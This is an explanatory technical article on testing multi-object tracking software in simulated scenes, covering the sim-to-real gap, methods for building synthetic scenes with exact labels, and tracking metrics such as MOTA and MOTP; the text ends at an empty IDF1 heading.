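# Validating AI object tracking in simulation, and whether the results hold in the real world

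## What a simulated tracking test is meant to show

Multi-object tracking is the task of finding every object of interest in a stream of sensor data, usually video, and following each one over time. Self-driving cars use it to follow other road users, and surveillance systems and sports analysts use it to follow people. The software, called a tracker, returns numbered boxes for each frame, and each number should stay with the same person or vehicle until that person or vehicle leaves the scene. Developers need to know how often a tracker goes wrong before anyone relies on it, and they can do part of the testing in simulation. A computer renders an artificial street, the tracker processes the images, and the developers compare its output with the ground truth, meaning the true positions and identities, which the renderer already holds. What developers can conclude about a real street from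 a good result depends on which parts of the tracker the test exercised and what exactly they wanted to know.

### How a tracker works

Most trackers find the objects in each frame and then link them across frames. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form of this design. A detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled images, draws a box round each object and gives it a confidence score, and the tracker discards boxes that score below a threshold. A motion model, usually a Kalman filter, predicts where each existing track should appear in the new frame. The filter keeps a running estimate of a box's position, size and velocity, moves the box forward as if the velocity were constant, and corrects the estimate when a matching detection arrives.

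The association step pairs predicted boxes with detected ones. It usually measures their overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. A standard matching procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, then finds the best set of one-to-one pairings. Many trackers also compare how objects look, using an appearance descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the image inside each box. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) lists the network that produces this descriptor as one of the four standard blocks of a tracker, along with detection, prediction and association.

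A tracker also needs rules for starting and deleting tracks. A detection that matches no existing track may be a new object or a detector error, and a track with no matching detection may belong to an object that has left or one that is out of sight. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) handles both cases in the usual way, creating a track only after an object has matched for several frames in a row and keeping an unmatched track for a set number of frames before deleting it.

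Suppose a pedestrian walks from left to right and passes behind a parked van. In the image, her box is 40 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels a frame. As the van begins to cover her, the detector's confidence may drop below the threshold while half of her is still in view. The box may instead shrink, and the Kalman filter may treat this as a real change in size. Yang and colleagues describe such changes as a cause of lost identities, and some trackers freeze a box's dimensions while its track has no detections.

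Once she is out of sight, the filter keeps moving her box 4 pixels per frame. If she keeps walking, the prediction will be roughly right when she emerges. If she stops behind the van for ten frames, the prediction ends up 40 pixels ahead of her. For two boxes of the same size and width w, offset sideways by d, the IoU is (w − d)/(w + d). With boxes 40 pixels wide, that is one third at an offset of 20 pixels and zero at 40. The association step then finds no overlap, and the tracker gives her a new number, an error called an identity switch. The term also applies when another pedestrian steps out at the predicted spot and receives her old number. An appearance descriptor might prevent either error if the two people are dressed differently and enough of her is visible.

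The rules for track birth and death can fail here too, and fixing one fault tends to cause another. If the van hides her for longer than the tracker keeps unmatched tracks, she gets a new identity when she reappears. A longer memory fixes that but leaves more old tracks that can be matched to the wrong person. *Cross-Domain Tracker Adaptation Without Target-Domain Labels via Vision-Language Agents* (Davila, Balakrishnan and Cochran, 2026) describes an automatic tuner whose remedies include lengthening the memory when tracks break into fragments and shortening it when identities switch often. The waiting period for new tracks involves a similar trade-off. A long wait suppresses ghost tracks, which follow nothing real (a reflection in the van's window, for example), but it also delays the report of a child who runs out from behind the van, when a car has the least time to brake.

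A newer family of trackers uses a single transformer network trained to both detect objects and link them across frames. *Dual-level Adaptation for Multi-Object Tracking* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this approach as the other main line of research. These trackers have fewer separate steps to inspect, but they still have to work out which person has reappeared from behind a van.

### Why real test data are scarce

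Scoring a tracker on real video requires someone to mark every object in every frame and give each object the same number throughout. MOT20, a widely used set of pedestrian videos, has only eight scenes but contains 1.65 million boxes, according to *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025). Human labels are also inconsistent. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) found that the boxes in KITTI, a set of driving videos from Karlsruhe, Germany, were slightly larger than the cars, with margins that varied between annotators. They also found no common standard for calling a car "partly" or "largely" hidden. The labels are therefore least reliable when an object disappears behind another, which is also when trackers struggle.

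Physical tests can also be dangerous. Researchers cannot repeatedly have people step in front of cars to collect a decent sample, and waiting for such events takes too long. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a developer would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A software change can require new evidence. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed practitioners at nine driving companies, who said that physical tests are costly, slow and potentially hazardous, and that rare situations are hard even to anticipate.

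Nobody can film the same real scene twice with only the weather changed. A foggy recording will also differ from a clear one in its traffic, its pedestrians and the path of the camera. *CD-RMOT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for trackers that follow objects described in words, gives this as the reason real video alone cannot show whether a tracker failed because of the visual conditions or because of what was in the scene. In a simulator, the same woman can pass behind the same van at the same speed, once in sunshine and once in fog. The benchmark also includes real footage, because purely synthetic scenes may leave out the difference in realism that a working tracker has to cope with.

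### Distribution shift and its kinds

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. For trackers, the term covers several different changes, which are worth separating because they degrade different parts of the pipeline.

A shift in **appearance** (light, weather, clothing, the look of rendered surfaces) affects the detector and the appearance descriptor, though not necessarily equally, but not the motion model. In *DARTH*, Segu, Schiele and Yu (2023) trained a tracker on ordinary pedestrian scenes from MOT17 and ran it on DanceTrack, which shows groups of nearly identical dancers. Detection accuracy fell from 57.2 to 52.4 out of 100. Association accuracy, which measures how well the tracker keeps identities, fell from 57.4 to 9.0, and a test that scored only detection would have missed nearly all of this drop. The tracker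 links people by their looks, so the resemblance between dancers probably explains more of the drop than their unusual movement does.

A shift in the **sensor** can be a change in resolution, lens, mounting or frame rate. At a third of the original frame rate, the pedestrian in the example moves 12 pixels between frames instead of 4, and a fast car may move more than its own width, so even a slightly wrong prediction leaves no overlap to match on. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking*, judged motion cues unreliable for this reason on BDD100K, a large collection of real driving videos with a low frame rate.

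Objects can move differently in two scenes that look the same. Predicting that people will keep a constant velocity works when they walk along a pavement but fails when they spin, reverse or stop. Qin and colleagues report that ByteTrack, a popular tracker, does well with motion cues on MOT17 and MOT20 but very poorly with them on dance and sports footage. They also cite the settings of another tracker, GHOST, which works best with motion weighted at 60% for MOT17, 80% for MOT20 and 40% for DanceTrack. No single setting suits all of these scenes, so a developer who tunes a tracker in simulation is in effect tuning it to the way the simulated people walk.

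**Crowding** causes occlusion, and it also causes errors in the detector's clean-up step. Detectors often mark one person several times, so this step deletes any box that overlaps heavily with a more confident one. In a dense crowd, it also deletes boxes around real people who stand close together. Davila and colleagues applied the best settings for MOT17 to the much denser MOT20, using the same detector and tracker. Those settings scored 26.7 out of 100 on HOTA, which weighs detection and identity-keeping equally, while the best settings for each MOT20 scene scored 35.7. In *MOTCOM*, Pedersen, Haurum and colleagues (2022) found that a measure built from occlusion, erratic motion and visual similarity described the complexity of a sequence far better than density or the number of tracks. A simulator with the right number of pedestrians may therefore still produce a crowd that is easier to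 track than a real one.

**Camera motion** moves every bounding box at once. When a car with a camera turns, the whole image slides sideways, so every track's predicted position in the image is wrong. Many trackers correct for this by aligning successive frames to estimate the camera's movement. A fixed camera doesn't test that correction, so a good score with one is weak evidence that a tracker will work well on a moving vehicle.

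Guo and colleagues add a change in object category, such as when a tracker has to follow a type of object that was absent from its training data. In practice, these kinds of change occur together, as they clearly do in DanceTrack, and a simulator is useful because it can separate them.

### The simulation-to-reality gap

A simulated test also introduces its own shift, between the artificial scene and the real one. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between the results of a simulated test and those of the corresponding real test, so it cannot be judged from the images alone. Fidelity is the accuracy with which a simulation reproduces a stated property. One simulator might show photorealistic images in which every pedestrian walks at constant speed, while another shows crude images in which pedestrians follow paths recorded from real people. The first has high fidelity in appearance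 but low fidelity in motion. For a tracker that relies on motion, the second may well have the smaller gap.

Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving, describe two ways it can make test results misleading. A simulator that is easier than reality creates *false confidence*, because the test misses failures that occur on the road. A simulator can also create *false alarms*, which are failures that do not recur in reality, so engineers end up investigating a fault in the simulator instead of one in the tracker.

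The same simulated scene can make one tracker look better than it would on a real street and another look worse. Suppose the simulated pedestrians never pause behind vans, and the designers built them all from six body models in six outfits. A tracker that links people by motion will do well, because nobody stops while hidden and causes its prediction to overshoot. A tracker that links people by appearance will swap identities between pedestrians in the same outfit, which it might rarely do on a street where people dress differently. Calling the simulator "optimistic" or "pessimistic" therefore means very little unless you name the system under test.

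False confidence is also harder to discover than a false alarm, because it gives the team no particular scene to re-stage. A team that investigates a false alarm can re-stage the scene and discover that the failure does not recur.

The literature is of limited help in judging which discrepancies matter. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 61 of the 235 studies reported measurements from more than one family, such as both how closely sensor signals matched and how the driving system behaved. They caution that even those measurements do not establish that a given discrepancy changed a test verdict.

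### Four claims that a simulated test may support

A developer who reports a simulated result may be making any of four claims about reality:

- **Score:** the tracker's real score will be about this high.
- **Ranking:** tracker A is better than tracker B.
- **Cost:** this condition, fog for instance, takes this much off the score.
- **Failure:** the tracker will make this particular error in reality too.

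Some invented numbers show why a simulator can serve one claim and fail another. Let tracker A score 70 on real streets and tracker B 66, and let a simulator with clean images and orderly traffic add 8 points to each. The score claim is off by 8 points. The ranking is right, because the error disappears when one subtracts B's score from A's. Now let B depend heavily on appearance, so that the clean images add 14 points to its score. The simulator reports 78 for A and 80 for B, and the ranking is wrong. With "gap" standing for the simulated score minus the real one, the rule is:

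simulated difference between A and B = real difference + (gap for A − gap for B)

The drop in tracking performance caused by a condition is calculated the same way, with clear weather and fog in place of A and B. If the simulated fog is too thick, the measured drop will be too large, no matter how closely the clear scenes match reality.

The four claims therefore need different evidence. To support a *score* claim, a developer has to show that the gap is small, or at least known, using labelled real recordings that represent the operating conditions (the places, weather, light, traffic and sensor settings in which the system is meant to work). A small gap for one tracker in one sunny city does not show that the gap is small for another tracker or in rain. If the gap were small for every tracker in every condition, the ranking and cost claims would mostly follow, but that is hard to show,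 and a developer with enough real data to show it would have little need for the simulator.

A *ranking* claim requires less of the simulator. The absolute scores can be wrong as long as several trackers, including some close rivals, finish in the same order in simulation and in the real world. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers often compare trackers that use different detectors, settings and data, so a ranking may reflect the tuning more than the method. The real-world order can also vary. In real multi-camera footage, *ReWorld-Track* (2026) found that the order of methods changed with the choice of score and with whether the cameras and scenes were familiar from training. A ranking claim is therefore incomplete without the conditions and the score.

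Simulators have the most to offer in measuring how much a condition such as fog degrades tracking, but these measurements are also the hardest to check. Developers can render the same scene with and without fog by changing the settings. To confirm the result, they need real recordings that differ only in fog, and they turned to simulation because they lacked them. Without such recordings, they can still check whether the simulated condition affects the sensor as the real one does. It may not. The rain in Gaidon and colleagues' synthetic videos, for example, was a simple particle effect that left out the refraction of drops on the camera.

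Averages can't establish a *failure* claim, because a tracker might lose one pedestrian in twenty both in simulation and on the street, but in entirely different situations. Testing the claim requires staging the simulated failure in each scene on a test track and seeing whether it happens again. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which simulated failures carried over only partially to the corresponding physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driving-assistance system. A single track run without the failure does not refute the claim. A practitioner whom Song and colleagues interviewed described critical failures that appear only occasionally, even under identical conditions, so a fair check needs repeated runs.

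Practitioners in the same interviews judged a simulator's fidelity relative to its purpose, so one that is good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be unfit for testing how it perceives. The sample was small, with only nine people, most of them contacts of the researchers, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion. The principle also applies to the parts of a tracker. A simulator that skips the images and gives the association step ready-made boxes with realistic paths may allow a fair comparison of two association methods, but it provides no evidence about the detector.

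### Training on synthetic data is a different matter

Developers also use synthetic scenes to train trackers, but success there doesn't prove that the scenes are realistic. Exaggerated or unbalanced scenes may still teach the network something useful, and if the developer then tests the tracker on real video, the score already reflects any harm done by flawed rendering. When the developer validates a tracker on synthetic video, the score itself depends on the rendering, and no later step corrects for its flaws.

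Gaidon and colleagues used synthetic copies of five real KITTI videos both to test trackers and to train them. Two trackers already trained on real data had average scores on the copies within half a point of their scores on the originals, though the tracker settings were chosen partly to make the scores agree. The training experiments used seven other real videos for testing. One tracker scored 64.3% on MOTA (which penalizes misses, false detections and identity switches) after training only on the copies, and 71.9% after training only on the originals. The other scored 63.7% and 78.1%. Training on synthetic video and then on real video gave the best results, 76.7% and 78.7%. That last result is a good reason to train on the copies, but on its own it doesn't show that scores measured on them are reliable.

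Training and testing a tracker in the same simulator adds a further hazard, because its score there can be much higher than its score on real roads. Segu and colleagues trained a tracker on SHIFT, a synthetic driving dataset, and measured a HOTA of 55.2 on SHIFT and 17.3 on the real videos of BDD100K. The 38-point drop does not isolate the effect of moving from simulation to real video, because the two datasets also differ in their roads, traffic and cameras.

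## Building synthetic scenes and their ground truth

The four main ways to make synthetic test scenes are to author a scene in a game engine, copy a real recording into a game engine, reconstruct a place from a real drive's sensor data, or generate video with a neural network. The methods differ in how freely developers can change the scene and, more importantly for a test, in where the labels come from. A game engine computes its labels from the same 3D scene it draws. A reconstruction usually takes the labels of moving objects from the original recording, including any mistakes, and a generated video may not show what its labels describe.

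### Scenes authored in a game engine

A game engine stores a 3D scene, moves the objects in it and draws the view from a virtual camera. Unity and Unreal Engine are both widely used, and CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, runs on Unreal. The developer supplies 3D models, a map, lighting and rules for how people and vehicles move, and can change any of these later.

*Generating Synthetic Training Data for Video Surveillance Applications* (Eschner, 2019) describes a scene of this kind, built in Unity to test surveillance trackers. Eschner modelled the side entrance of an office building from photographs and measurements, marked where characters could walk and placed waypoints for them to visit. Each character heads for a random spot near its next waypoint, so two characters on the same route take slightly different paths. The user sets the time of day, the wind and the number of characters,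 and can add noise, blur or a glow around bright areas. However, the framework has only eight character models, so many characters in a crowded scene will look alike.

Fabbri, Brasó and colleagues (2021), in *MOTSynth*, got far more variety by using the ready-made city of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They placed cameras by hand and set the number of pedestrians, their actions and their paths. For the densest crowds, they planned routes for whole groups and let the game's collision avoidance handle the details. Scripting 256 scenes took 16 hours, and they added 128 more from an earlier dataset. Recording every scene once by day and once by night, in random weather, gave them 768 clips and more than 40 million boxes, about 25 times as many as MOT20. They varied clothes, bags and hair on 579 body models to produce over 9,500 distinct pedestrians. Using a finished game saves the work of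 building a city but limits the scenes to what the game allows. Eschner raises this objection against an earlier dataset made with the same game.

In a warehouse with many cameras, the tracker also has to recognise a person who leaves one camera's view and enters another's. NVIDIA's *Simulation & Synthetic Data* describes how to make such scenes in Isaac Sim, the company's robotics simulator, and convert the labels to the MOT17 and MOT20 benchmark format. It recommends covering the entire floor plan and capturing each person from three or four viewpoints. This is sensible for collecting data, but a test built this way has no blind spots. If the real building has some, the developer should reproduce them in the simulation.

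### Copying a real recording

Gaidon and colleagues call their copies of the five KITTI videos Virtual KITTI. To position the cars, they used the human labels and the GPS and motion-sensor record of the camera's path. The labels give each car's position relative to the camera, so they added the camera's own position to place the car in the virtual world. They took car models from Unity's online store and laid the main roads along the camera's path. They placed the side roads, trees and buildings by hand, and set the sunlight by comparing shadows in the real and virtual images. Building each world took about one person-day.

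The result is a real recording paired with a synthetic scene that reproduces its camera path and objects. Scripts can then change one thing at a time in the synthetic scene. Virtual KITTI has versions with the camera turned 15 degrees to either side, with morning or sunset light, and with overcast skies, fog or rain. The same scripts could change the number of cars or their speeds and routes.

*Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) later re-rendered the five scenes with newer lighting and materials, and added a second camera about half a metre to the right of the first. The geometry and trajectories stayed the same, so if a tracker behaves differently on the two sets of clones, the cause is how the scenes look, not how the cars move.

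A less obvious advantage of a clone is that its labels stay correct even when the original annotator misplaced a car. If a KITTI annotator placed a car half a metre too far forward, the virtual car will be too far forward as well. The clone then doesn't match the recording perfectly, but its label still fits the virtual car.

### Four renderings of every moment

Gaidon and colleagues have the engine draw each moment of the scene four times:

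1. The photorealistic pass draws the scene with its materials, light and shadows. The tracker sees only this image.
2. The depth pass saves the distance from the camera to the nearest surface at every pixel. The engine already holds these distances, because it needs them to work out which objects hide others.
3. The segmentation pass replaces every material with an "unlit" one that ignores light and shadow, and paints each object of interest in its own flat colour. All the pixels of one colour form that object's mask, meaning the part of the image where it is visible.
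4. The optical-flow pass records how far each pixel's content has moved since the previous frame. The engine knows where the camera and every object were in both frames, so it can calculate the movement and doesn't have to estimate it from the images.

On an ordinary desktop computer, the whole process ran at five to eight frames a second. Eschner's framework instead saves each frame only twice, once as a picture and once in label colours. The colours are as far apart in hue as possible, so that software can still separate them after video compression. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists separate virtual cameras for depth, segmentation and optical-flow images, alongside the ordinary colour camera.

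### From a 3D object to a tracking label

A tracking benchmark needs a numbered box in each frame. Gaidon and colleagues get it from the 3D box that encloses the object, by projecting its corners into the image. For a simple camera without lens distortion, a point at sideways distance X and forward distance Z appears at the horizontal position

x = f · X / Z + c

where f is the focal length in pixels and c is the image centre. The vertical position follows the same rule. The label is the rectangle that encloses the projected corners, cut off at the edge of the image. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 10 metres away is 800 × 0.5 / 10 = 40 pixels wide, like the woman who walked behind the van in the earlier example. Seen from a drone 80 metres above her, the same half metre covers 5 pixels. Drone footage can therefore use the same virtual street, but it is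 a very different test, since an appearance descriptor has almost nothing to work with and a prediction that is 5 pixels off no longer overlaps her at all.

The engine also attaches the object's permanent ID number to each bounding box. When someone steps out from behind a van, a human annotator has to judge whether it is the same person who went behind it, but the engine can look up the number.

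Two further values describe how much of the object the camera can see. The truncation rate measures how far an object extends beyond the edge of the image. Gaidon and colleagues divide the volume of the whole 3D box by the volume of the part within the camera's view, so a car entirely in view scores 1 and a car half outside it scores 2. The occupancy rate, which is for objects that stand behind others, is the number of pixels in the object's mask divided by the area of its projected box. If the woman's box is 40 by 120 pixels (4,800 in all) and her mask has 2,880 pixels, her occupancy rate is 0.6 even though nothing hides her, because a person doesn't fill a rectangle. When the van covers half of her, the rate drops to 0.3.

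A car's mask stays complete even when fog makes the car invisible, so Gaidon and colleagues also calculate each object's visibility from the formula that generates the fog.

### What exact labels are exact about

An engine's labels give the exact position, size and identity of each virtual object, but the objects may not look or move like real ones. Eschner ran two trackers on real surveillance clips and on synthetic reconstructions of them, and both did better on the real video. Eschner concluded that the synthetic scenes were of limited use for evaluating trackers, even though their labels had no annotation mistakes.

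The developer also has to decide whether the labels should cover the whole object or only its visible part. When the van hides half of the woman, the projected 3D box is still 40 pixels wide, while a box drawn around her mask is 20. Both are exact, but a tracker that outputs one will lose overlap if the test labels use the other.

An engine can also label objects that are too small or too hidden to recognize in the image, such as a car that covers three pixels or a person entirely behind a wall. A fair test must not penalize the tracker for missing these, so someone has to decide where to set the cutoff. Gaidon and colleagues ignored cars smaller than 25 pixels. For each video, they also chose truncation and occupancy limits that matched the original KITTI annotations as closely as possible, so which cars count still depends on human judgement.

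### Scenes reconstructed from sensor logs

Reconstruction starts from the recorded images of a real drive, often with lidar measurements as well (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Software fits a 3D model to the recording until the model, seen from the recorded camera positions, reproduces the recorded images. Many recent systems use Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from a very large number of soft, partly transparent blobs, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. To colour a pixel, the renderer goes through the blobs along the line of sight from front to back:

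colour = Σ cᵢ αᵢ Tᵢ, with Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is a blob's colour, αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel and Tᵢ is the share of light that the blobs in front let through. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the second 0.5, the first contributes 60% of its colour and the second contributes 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of its colour.

Traffic couldn't move in a single solid model of a street, so recent systems separate the moving objects from the fixed background, as the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes. In *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Patakin, Shirokov and colleagues (2026) attach each moving object's blobs to a box that travels along a path, and model people as adjustable human bodies. A developer can then delete or reroute a car, or move the camera. CARLA can load scenes that NVIDIA's NuRec software has reconstructed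 from recordings, and CARLA's documentation gives the example of adding a child who follows a bouncing ball into the road.

The boxes that hold the moving objects come from the log, and in large collections an automatic labeller often produces them. This is a problem for a tracking test because the labeller is itself a tracker. If it gave the woman a new number when she came out from behind the van, the test would count an identity switch against a system that correctly kept her old number. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), which presents a driving simulator based on generated video, reports that raw logs also contain misaligned boxes. It checks for them by projecting the 3D boxes into the image and comparing them with masks of the visible objects. It also discards clips with more than 20 boxes per frame or an average speed above 45 km/h. This may be reasonable for training data, but a test set filtered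 the same way would lack the crowds in which trackers most often fail.

A reconstruction is least reliable in areas the cameras didn't record. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) lists blur, ghosting, missing content and floating shapes as faults that appear when the virtual camera moves far from the recorded path. Moving an object can cause similar faults. If the recording shows a van only from behind, turning it around exposes a front that the cameras never recorded.

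NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) turns a drive of 10 to 20 seconds into an editable 3D scene in about 1.5 seconds, while NVIDIA's earlier method needs around 75 minutes. On the public Waymo driving dataset, Instant NuRec's images scored 28.3 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, but only 24.9 in the regions with vehicles and other movable objects, which matter most to a tracker. The lower score means roughly twice the squared error in those regions. The comparison used images of only 240 by 160 pixels, and the frames it checked came from the same two-second stretches of driving as the input, so it gives little evidence of how accurate the images are from new viewpoints.

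NVIDIA tested new viewpoints on its own data by running a 3D detector on the re-rendered scenes and comparing its precision and recall with those on real images. The results were close to those of the slower method. But detection scores treat each frame separately, so they wouldn't reveal a pedestrian whose appearance changes from one frame to the next. According to the paper, the system also can't reproduce fast changes of shape, such as a pedestrian's moving limbs, because it describes each movement with only three points in time.

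NVIDIA also ran five versions of driving software through 140 scenes and found that they ranked in the same order with the fast reconstructions as with the slow ones. This is good evidence that the fast method can replace the slow one, but the comparison included no real driving, so it doesn't show whether the ranking holds on a road.

Other tools leave the traffic out of the reconstruction. *Cam2Sim* (2026) converts recordings into CARLA scenarios with Gaussian-splatted surroundings, but lists moving objects as future work. A tracking test would still have to use CARLA's own models for the cars and people, which would have exact labels but look artificial against the realistic background.

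### Video from world models

A world model here is a neural network trained on large amounts of video to predict how a scene will look next. OmniDreams was trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. It starts from one image, a text prompt and a simple diagram of the scene, which shows lane lines and a 3D box for each road user from the camera's viewpoint. It then generates a few frames at a time (eight in the single-camera version), using earlier frames as memory. A developer can change the weather or light by editing the prompt, and the traffic by moving the boxes.

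These boxes also serve as the labels, which is the method's weak point. An engine produces both the image and the labels from the same scene, but a world model takes each box as an instruction and may draw the car slightly to one side or not at all. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA system that works from similar diagrams, requires the video to match the layout closely so that it is useful for training detectors. Testing needs that match even more, because a tracker that correctly reports nothing when the model leaves out a car is counted as missing it, and detecting a car that the model added is counted as a false alarm.

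Researchers check how well a video follows its boxes by running a detector on it. In NVIDIA's test on 1,000 clips, the finished version of OmniDreams scored 0.40 out of 1 for 3D vehicle detection, and an intermediate version scored 0.22. Because the detector was the same, the intermediate version must have drawn the vehicles less accurately or less recognisably, although its nominal labels were just as good. The 0.40 is hard to interpret because NVIDIA gives no score for the same detector on the corresponding real videos, so a reader can't tell the detector's mistakes from the model's. The boxes clearly help, though. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) shows clips in which road users are missing or misplaced when the model has no boxes and appear correctly when it does, but these are selected examples and not a measured rate.

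Throwing out every clip in which the detector disagrees with the labeled boxes would make the test easier than real driving. It would remove clips with wrong labels, but also clips in which the cars are hard to see because they are small, distant or half-hidden.

Keeping an object's identity consistent is a separate problem, and a detector can't check it. In OmniDreams, the shading of a box indicates which way the object faces and how far away it is, but when the woman comes out from behind the van, the model has to take her appearance from earlier frames. If it gives her a different coat, her box still has the right position and number, but she now looks like another person. Assigning her a new identity is then a reasonable result for a tracker, but the test counts it as an error.

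NVIDIA lists loss of identity as a typical fault of models that generate long videos piece by piece, and reports that a change in training reduced it. Quality still declined over time. NVIDIA measured the distance between generated and real video, which is lower when the two are more alike, and found that it rose from 96 in the first five seconds of a 20-second clip to 268 in the last five. That measure covers the whole image, so it doesn't show how often a particular pedestrian changed. *HelloWorld* (2026), which presents another driving world model, also treats a model's dependence on its own earlier output as a problem that training has to address, and argues that better-looking images alone don't make a model practical.

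General video generators offer less control. *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) collected over 500 driving clips from Sora, Veo 3 and similar products, and catalogued cases that were physically implausible or broke driving rules. It warns against using such clips as evaluation data without filtering them. The products have changed since then, but a clip made from a text prompt alone still comes without bounding boxes, so someone has to label it like real video. Models that work from a layout avoid this labeling only if a layout already exists, and the survey *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that accurate layouts are hard to collect.

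Some tools combine the methods. In *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025), MattRoweEAIF announced a link to Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that restyles CARLA's rendered video from a text prompt and can change the weather, buildings and vehicles. NVIDIA has also trained a version of OmniDreams to repair blur and ghosting in reconstructed scenes. In both cases, the labels describe the scene before the network altered it, so they stay correct only if the network doesn't change any object's outline or identity. The developer needs to check this.

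### Camera, lidar and radar models

A simulated camera can produce cleaner images than a real one, even when the labels are correct and the scene is realistic. An engine's basic camera records every pixel at the same instant through a clean lens. Real cameras add noise in poor light, and rain leaves drops on the lens. Many also have a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row, so a fast-moving car looks slanted. Developers can add these effects, as Eschner did with noise and blur, but they have to know how strong they are in the real camera.

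CARLA simulates lidar and radar by casting rays. For lidar, it traces a straight line for each laser pulse and records where the line meets a surface, producing a cloud of points. CARLA's *4th. Sensors and data* describes a second version of the lidar sensor that also gives the object and class each point belongs to, which is the lidar equivalent of the segmentation pass. The simulated radar returns points with their movement relative to the sensor.

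A simulator that stops each ray at the first surface leaves out many real effects. Laser light can pass through a window or bounce off a wet road, and radar waves that bounce off a metal barrier can make a car appear where there is none. Ghost tracks often begin with echoes like these, so a simulator without them will make a tracker's rules for starting tracks look better than they are. The 3D models also need non-visual information, such as how steel reflects radar, which a steel-colored texture doesn't provide. CARLA therefore supports SimReady, a standard for 3D models that includes properties for non-visual sensors.

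Patakin and colleagues address two of the omissions in their reconstructions. They give each blob separate opacities for the camera and lidar, because glass can be transparent to one and not the other. They also calculate when the sensor captured each point, and shift the sensor and moving objects accordingly. The timing matters a great deal for a spinning lidar. If the lidar turns ten times a second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres during one turn. If the car is in the direction where the sweep begins and ends, the sensor can record it twice, in two places. A simulator that captures the whole sweep in one instant shows the car only once, so it doesn't test whether the tracker can match the two recordings to the same car.

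## Scoring a tracker against exact ground truth

An evaluation program scores a tracker by matching its numbered boxes to the true ones, counting the errors and combining the counts. Exact labels remove the annotator's mistakes, but the evaluator still has to choose how close a box must be to count as a match and how heavily to penalize a lost identity.

### Matching predictions to true objects

The program usually measures agreement by intersection over union, the same measure of overlap that many trackers use to link boxes. A predicted box can match a true one only if their overlap reaches a threshold, most often 0.5. If the two boxes are the same size and differ only in horizontal position, that threshold allows an offset of up to a third of their width, or about 13 pixels for a pedestrian's box that is 40 pixels wide.

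Most programs follow some version of the procedure that Bernardin and Stiefelhagen set out in *Evaluating Multiple Object Tracking Performance* (2008). For each frame:

1. Keep every pairing from the previous frame that still meets the threshold.
2. Pair the remaining objects and boxes one to one, choosing the set of pairs that agrees best overall. If an object's new track number differs from its last one, count an identity switch.
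3. Count every leftover object as a miss and every leftover box as a false alarm.

The first step stops the program from recording switches that don't matter. If a pedestrian's old track still overlaps her by 0.55 and a second box overlaps her by 0.8, she stays matched to the old track and the second box counts as a false alarm.

A box that falls just short of the threshold counts as two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Bernardin and Stiefelhagen defend counting both, arguing that a tracker that loses a lecturer for half of a recording is better than one that follows the empty blackboard for the same time.

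### MOTA and MOTP

Multiple object tracking accuracy, or MOTA, is one of the oldest tracking scores and, according to *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, still widely used. It adds up all three kinds of error:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / true boxes

Suppose a simulated clip shows 10 objects for 100 frames, which makes 1,000 true boxes. A tracker with 80 misses, 30 false alarms and 5 identity switches has 115 errors, so its MOTA is 1 − 0.115 = 0.885. A perfect tracker scores 1, and one with more errors than true boxes scores below zero.

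The scoring program has to add up the errors from all frames before dividing by the total number of ground-truth boxes. Bernardin and Stiefelhagen give the example of a tracker that misses all four objects in each of four frames, then correctly follows the one remaining object for four more. It has missed 16 of 20 boxes, or 80%, but averaging the miss rates of the eight frames gives only 50%. Averaging the scores of many simulated clips causes the same problem, because a nearly empty street then counts as much as a crowded crossing.

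MOTA doesn't show which errors a tracker makes. In a 2007 evaluation that Bernardin and Stiefelhagen report, three systems for tracking people in meeting rooms scored 59.7%, 59.6% and 59.6%. One missed 33% of the true positions and had a 5% false-alarm rate, while another missed 21% and had a 19% false-alarm rate. The first also made about twice as many identity errors as the second.

Identity errors have very little influence on MOTA. Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020) found in *HOTA* that, for the ten trackers then leading the MOT17 benchmark, misses and false alarms outnumbered identity switches by about 99 to 1 on average. MOTA also counts no switch when a track follows one pedestrian until she leaves and then jumps to a man who has just arrived, because he had no earlier track number. If a tracker changes someone's number by mistake, MOTA penalizes it for one switch, and for a second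 if it later restores the right number.

Multiple object tracking precision, or MOTP, measures how well the boxes fit:

MOTP = sum of the overlaps of all correct matches / number of correct matches

Bernardin and Stiefelhagen also define a version that averages distances, for which lower is better, so readers need to know which version a MOTP figure uses. MOTP leaves out missed objects, so a tracker that finds only the easy ones can score very well. The matching threshold also inflates scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the overlap version of MOTP can't fall below 0.5, and overlaps spread evenly over the permitted range would average 0.75.

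### IDF1

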